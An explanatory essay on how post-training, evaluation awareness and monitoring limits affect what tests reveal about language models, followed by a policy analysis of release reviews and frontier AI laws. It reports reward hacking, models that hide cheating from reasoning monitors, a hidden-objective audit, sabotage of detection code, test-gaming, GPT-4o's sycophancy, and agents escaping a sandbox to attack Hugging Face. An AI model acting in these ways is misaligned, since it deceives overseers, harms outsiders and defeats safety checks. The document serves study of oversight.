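A language model starts as a network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, are random. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights on an enormous collection of documents until the network predicts text well. Later stages turn it into an assistant or an agent. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) separates these stages by what they teach. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and learns their form. In preference tuning, it learns taste from a second model trained to predict which answers people like. If people like flattery, the model can learn to flatter, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work, and training makes whatever scored well more likely.

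That last stage takes place in practice environments, such as faulty software with tests to pass. If the model passes the tests without repairing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking, training rewards it as much as it would a real repair.

Developers also save many versions of a model and choose among them. Verma describes a comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 points with 500, so a choice based on the smaller test may depend heavily on chance.

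A final test measures the combined effect of these steps. Two models can give identical answers to every test question even though one learned to solve problems and the other learned what graders reward. They will differ only when a bad solution gets a good grade, so the tester has to think of such a case beforehand to tell them apart.

### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Researchers can reward a model for reaching the right answer to a math problem, called outcome scoring, or for each correct step, called process scoring. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Outcome scoring produced about as many right answers with less labelling, but getting sound reasoning as well required human labels on the steps or a reward model that approximated those labels. The researchers reduced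 wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

On those figures, 1,000 problems would previously have produced 832 right answers, about 116 of them by faulty reasoning. Afterwards they would produce 873, about 30 of them by faulty reasoning. Someone who checked only the answers would see 41 more right answers but miss that about 86 fewer came from faulty reasoning.

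Scoring individual steps also improved final answers on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a reward model to choose the best of many attempted solutions to competition mathematics problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, but scoring steps also did better in a smaller comparison with matched data.

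Developers still returned to scoring outcomes, partly because a program can check millions of answers without human labellers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded one model only for correct answers and a required format, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, but it found them hard to define and judge, and warned that a model would learn to exploit an automated judge.

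Models trained this way write long reasoning before they answer, which overseers can also inspect. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read this reasoning than when they see only a model's actions. It also cites earlier work in which such monitoring exposed reward hacking during training.

Basing rewards on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes similar results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward process had access to the model's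 reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the reward process, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

A tester who finds no mention of cheating in a finished model's reasoning needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised that reasoning during training. Otherwise, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it.

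Outcome rewards may also change behaviour that nobody scored. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of up to nine agents and rewarded only the team's result. In safety tests throughout training, the agents almost always refused harmful actions, and none joined a cyberattack. But in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report the problem to a human. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, though they did not isolate the cause. Testing only the final model's refusals would have missed this decline, and even a test of its reporting would have shown only a low rate, not the fall during training that gives reason to suspect the reward.

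### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model a secret objective to find out what investigators would need to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the rest, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training discouraged it from revealing this aim.

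Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used data searches, unusual prompts and interpretability methods, which look for recognisable concepts in a network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, much as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

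With four teams and one model, differences in skill or luck could explain part of the result. The search was also easier than it might be in practice, because the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. A fault that arises by accident may leave no evidence that obvious. In a later study, researchers who already knew the hidden objective got the model to reveal relevant information through prompting, by having it write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team's failure therefore shows only that a hidden objective can go undetected through several days of competent questioning.

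### Cheating that spread beyond its task

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by another Anthropic team in November 2025, showed how reward hacking could lead to unrelated misbehaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick made a program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

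The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on a range of safety tests. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do that.

They then applied ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

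The researchers also changed one instruction during reinforcement learning, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers suggest that the original training had linked cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission broke the link. Because only that instruction changed, the comparison shows that it had a large effect, which someone looking only at the rate of cheating would have missed.

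Anthropic's team chose vulnerable environments and told the model how to exploit them, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training. But it gives developers a reason to investigate cheating on a programming task even when the cheating seems harmless.

### A preference that passed through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading the training data would not prevent such problems. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they trained a "student" on the lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such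 effect.

The same thing happened when earlier training had made the teacher model broadly malicious. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

A short calculation shows why imitation can transfer a trait in this way. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights alter the model's output on some input. The teacher's output changes by about JΔ. A student that learns to match it, by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, takes a step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change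 is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's change was a small training step towards liking owls, imitating the teacher on numbers will, to a first approximation, either move the student towards liking owls or leave that preference unchanged.

The argument covers one small training step from shared starting weights, while real training involves many steps. Still, the experiments fit it, since the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. A developer who buys or reuses AI-written training data should therefore record which model wrote it. That record could reveal a risk that someone would miss even after reading every number on the lists.

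### When a model suspects a test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model acts in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a safety test passes every safe model and fails 90% of the unsafe ones. Then 910 models pass, and 10 of those, or 1.1%, are unsafe. If the unsafe models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that only 10% of them fail, then 990 models pass, and 90 of those, or 9.1%, are unsafe. In that case a tester learns almost nothing from a pass, because the chance that the model is unsafe has fallen only from 10% to 9.1%.

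The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that overseers depend on are weakening. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the report found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. Chow reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026), that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from almost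 nothing to near American levels.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the latter. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits, and an AI judge decided that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness, or whether it would have behaved better or worse.

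peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this for another Anthropic model by adding one sentence to a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. The sentence stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They are still a clear example of a test that could make a model look much more honest than it is.

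Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. A false description of the purpose moved results in the opposite direction from a true one. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a restriction that it would respect in real use.

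Given these results, an evaluator cannot correct test findings by assuming that real behaviour is worse by some fixed amount. Whether it is worse or better may depend on how the model interprets the test's subject.

Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

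### What behavioural tests can find

Testers can find a fault without knowing what caused it. Asking the student model about its favourite animal revealed the preference for owls, which reading its training data had not. The Anthropic team also used behavioural tests to detect the effects of reward hacking, although they had to test the model as an agent as well as in chat.

Measurements from training can be misleading on their own. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well. Seeing the problem required separate accuracy tests.

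Sometimes neither training curves nor evaluations reveal a bug in the training code. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. One faulty line replaced the separate values for each token, or piece of text, with an average over the whole sequence. This made the updates to the model wrong, but the training curves looked normal and the model seemed to improve on evaluations. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification.

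Training also produces far more material than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After discovering a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million, including records from reinforcement learning environments. A filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read these at one minute each. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, but this result depends on how well the filter and Claude detect such incidents.

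Even with complete records of a model's training, nobody could reliably predict exactly how it will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence about both training and the models themselves. Anthropic considers it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced an undiscovered fault running through a model's behaviour. Given its assessment of the models, it considers a severe fault of this kind "unlikely". The evidence about training therefore supports the more cautious judgement. But the report also lists as a limitation that test awareness among models may be more common than the company thinks, which would weaken the second judgement.

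Information about a model's training is most useful for planning and interpreting behavioural tests. If a developer knows that a model cheated in a programming environment, it can test for sabotage in agent tasks. If another model wrote the training data, the developer can look for that model's faults in the new one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

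### What outside evaluators can see

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence because they own all of them, but an outside evaluator may have only some. When METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misaligned models, its staff worked only from the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but could not compare that evidence with the training records. They also had less access to the model than even the unsuccessful team in the auditing game, which could question it.

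Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects to do its future work under different terms.

AISI can test models before release and, as in the Mythos 5 investigation, vary a scenario and study the model's written reasoning. This allows a much closer examination than reading a company's report. But access to a model does not by itself reveal which rewards and data produced its behaviour, or whether the model was trained on its own reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study based partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes that affect how well others can oversee their models.

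Outside access can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic came across the transcripts its first search had missed, along with the fourth incident, while assembling records to share with METR.

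## Which stage of development do release reviews and frontier AI laws examine?

Outside evaluators see a model only when its developer lets them, so most checking happens inside the company. Much of it is considered in a release review, where staff look at test results and decide whether to release the model to the public. OpenAI found in April 2025 that such a review can go wrong even when most of the results are good.

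### An update that did well in tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes behind the April update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they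 had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If clicks make up 20% of the total score, the candid reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of clicks would both look fine when tested alone, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

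OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned with harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
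| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the metrics, and it released the update because the trial users liked it.

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured users' approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of clicks the update had trained the model on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. More trial users would have made the result more precise, but would not have shown that approval was the wrong thing to measure.

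By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

Most of the changes OpenAI then announced concerned the release review. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the measurements looked good. In its first post about the incident, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques, but gave no details.

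A better review might well have stopped this update, since the testers had warned OpenAI. But a review can only hold a model back, and staff must then work out which training signal caused the problem. A release review also doesn't cover models that a company uses but doesn't release.

### Models at work inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already doing useful work, unlike a tool still under development.

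The same model can pose different risks inside the company than outside it. Customers usually get a version that refuses harmful requests and has limited permissions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. So tests of the customer version may not show how the internal version will behave.

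Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because companies use their models to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents mainly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output, and people set the research priorities.

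OpenAI updated these figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents completed 46% of delegated tasks without human intervention when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed during this period, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

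The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. If a researcher doesn't notice that an agent has failed at a monitoring task, the people who later review the model may have an incomplete record of its training.

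There is some evidence that agents influence the models themselves. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

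These figures show that a model can affect its successors before anyone decides whether to release it, though they do not show that agents have put dangerous faults into later models.

### The July 2026 break-in

A model can also harm outsiders before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated computing environments, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

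Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had unusual access, but Greenblatt (2026) notes in his own summary of the investigation that the count covers July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as part of the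 incident.

A release review could not have prevented the attack, because nobody was deciding whether to release anything. The decisions that mattered were whether to run the evaluation without the usual safeguards and how to isolate and monitor the agents. Training may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

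OpenAI responded partly by strengthening earlier checks. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI therefore no longer checks its models only at release, though these are its own rules and it can change them.

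OpenAI's compute records also show researchers shifting work to other models after the company restricted one. On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in the company's framework, so OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on September 1. In the week after the restriction, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the other models had been using roughly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

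The restriction may still have reduced the risk, since the other models were not under the same suspicion. But most of the computing power moved to other work, so a regulator could not slow research overall by restricting a single model.

### Three gaps in frontier AI law

Kwon and Casper examined how laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, treated internal deployment as of January 2026. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessment at fixed moments, and missing information. However, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, and the EU's rules probably cover much of it.

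| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably covered in most cases | Explicitly covered | Explicitly covered, with a link to New York |
| Detailed or public report on a model | When the developer puts it on the market | Before the developer offers it to others | Before the developer offers it to others |
| Routine information on internal use | General description of safety procedures | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
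| Reports of incidents | For serious incidents at any stage | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No equivalent to New York's register | None | Every two years |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show how they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

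As with laws on automated decisions, a law's trigger and its duties can apply at different steps. Both state laws require a public report when a developer deploys a frontier model, which they define as making it available to a third party. Large developers must separately explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so if 20 researchers use a model every day for a month, a company might call this a small trial, while a regulator might call it extensive because the model is writing code for its successor.

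Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act would cover most working internal models, though key boundaries are untested. The act's rules for general-purpose models refer to putting a model on the market, which seems to leave internal models out. But its explanatory text treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. The act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not apply to AI that speeds up commercial model development.

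Even a model that is clearly covered may change after its assessment. Customers want a product to stay fairly stable, but a company can retrain an internal system every day or connect it to new tools. Both the EU code and the state laws largely let the company decide which changes matter. The code requires a new assessment if the old safety argument no longer holds, and the state laws rely on regular reports and the company's own criteria for important changes.

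Suppose a company reassesses a model if an update raises its score on a test of dangerous skills by at least 5%. If the company compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each raise the score by 4% would increase it by 48% in total without triggering a reassessment. If it instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second update would trigger a reassessment, because the total increase would be 8.2%. A law could close this loophole by specifying which earlier version to compare against, but a company could still choose a test that misses the change.

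Regulators also lack information about internal models. A released model attracts customers, researchers and journalists, who may report problems even if the developer does not. A regulator may need to learn that an internal model exists before it can ask for more information. Kwon and Casper give the example of a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have let officials request code, training data and model weights from developers. Officials would first have had to know which companies to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would have applied only when the model left the developer's custody.

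Under New York's registration requirement, officials would know which large developers to ask, but not which models those developers use internally. California has no such register, but its law, unlike New York's, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report concerns. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments instead of the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to verify the summaries independently.

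A developer may also have less to report if it investigates less. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use (quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do less of it. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring developers to publish how they assess risks from internal use, but it does not prescribe how thorough the assessments must be.

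Companies have legitimate reasons to resist wider disclosure. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that reports could leak trade secrets and that a broad definition of deployment could burden ordinary research. They point out that regulators in fields such as banking and nuclear power check confidential information without publishing it. An AI regulator could in principle protect trade secrets the same way, but it would need secure facilities and staff who understand the evidence.

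### Whether the break-in had to be reported

The Hugging Face attack in July tested how the state laws work in practice. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack did not fall into any of those three categories.

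The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider the first two conditions arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. They think the catastrophic risk condition would be hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

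KQED interprets the exception for tests more broadly and says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the governor's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

California's law covered internal use in general but did not require a report of the most prominent harm that such use had caused so far. This gap came more from the law's definition of an incident than from its scope. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even if no serious harm follows. They would also shift attention from deployment to models that are not public.

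OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies had no such incidents or did not disclose them.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This monitoring would cover the July attack. It might miss an agent that damaged only its developer's systems, though OpenAI also asked for stronger security throughout development.

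California has since begun adding to its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). Whether these measures reach training and internal use will depend on what the new standards require and what the assessors may inspect.

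A company can also be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Lawsuits can give developers a reason to secure their tests, but they come only after the harm, and only if somebody discovers who caused it.

### Federal checks before release

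The US government has so far concentrated on the period just before release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before developers release them. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release, officials would have access to it for at most the last 30 days. They would not see a model the company never intends to release.

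The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. These interventions controlled who outside the companies could use the models, but did not stop OpenAI from testing agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol the following month.

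*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three broader proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

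The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Requiring approval before release would give officials real power, because a company would need their consent to proceed. But even a rule that covered updates might not have caught the GPT-4o problem. A regulator who relied on OpenAI's test results would have seen good scores and satisfied users. To catch the problem, the regulator would have needed a test for sycophancy, or to take the testers' unease more seriously than OpenAI did.

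Approval before release would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during an evaluation. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the test beforehand, but only if their job included reviewing research as well as release candidates. They would also need access to live monitoring and the authority to halt a test, because OpenAI's own staff were on site and Hugging Face still stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it.

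The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would apply at any stage, because a company would be responsible for its model's unintended actions against others whether or not it had released the model. That could encourage developers to fix problems early, including ones no regulator has thought of. It would not help with faults whose effects are hard to trace, such as a small error that an internal agent introduces into another model's training. Most of the draft act's measures would also not start for 18 months.

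### Thresholds based on training compute

Many laws that place duties on frontier models define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

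A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute for pretraining, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's, unless later training adds enough to cross it.

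This makes compute a useful early trigger. It doesn't depend on a release date or on how a model performs in a test, and a regulator could in principle check it against records of the hardware used. The EU requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which may be before training ends.

Compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations the way California's SB 53 does, those models are not frontier models under the law, so it does not require a public report when one is released. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway, but another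 developer might not.

Anthropic would still have duties as a company under SB 53 if it had trained any model above the law's compute threshold. A developer whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

As their methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below the EU's threshold as well. Efficiency gains would make up the tenfold difference between the two thresholds in about 15 months.

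Lawmakers could lower the thresholds regularly, but this would bring in more models that pose little risk. The European Commission can instead designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. In California, the Department of Technology can suggest changes to which developers the law covers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, but the legislature has to adopt them.

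Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does inside the company, for example whether staff rely on it for important work or let it use sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would cover an efficient but powerful model, although regulators would depend on the company to report how it uses the model. They also mention applying duties once a company uses more than a set amount of compute to run a model. That would be easier to check and would apply even if the company never released the model. A company could still do something dangerous below that threshold, because a small number of agents can cause harm if they have access to a sensitive system.

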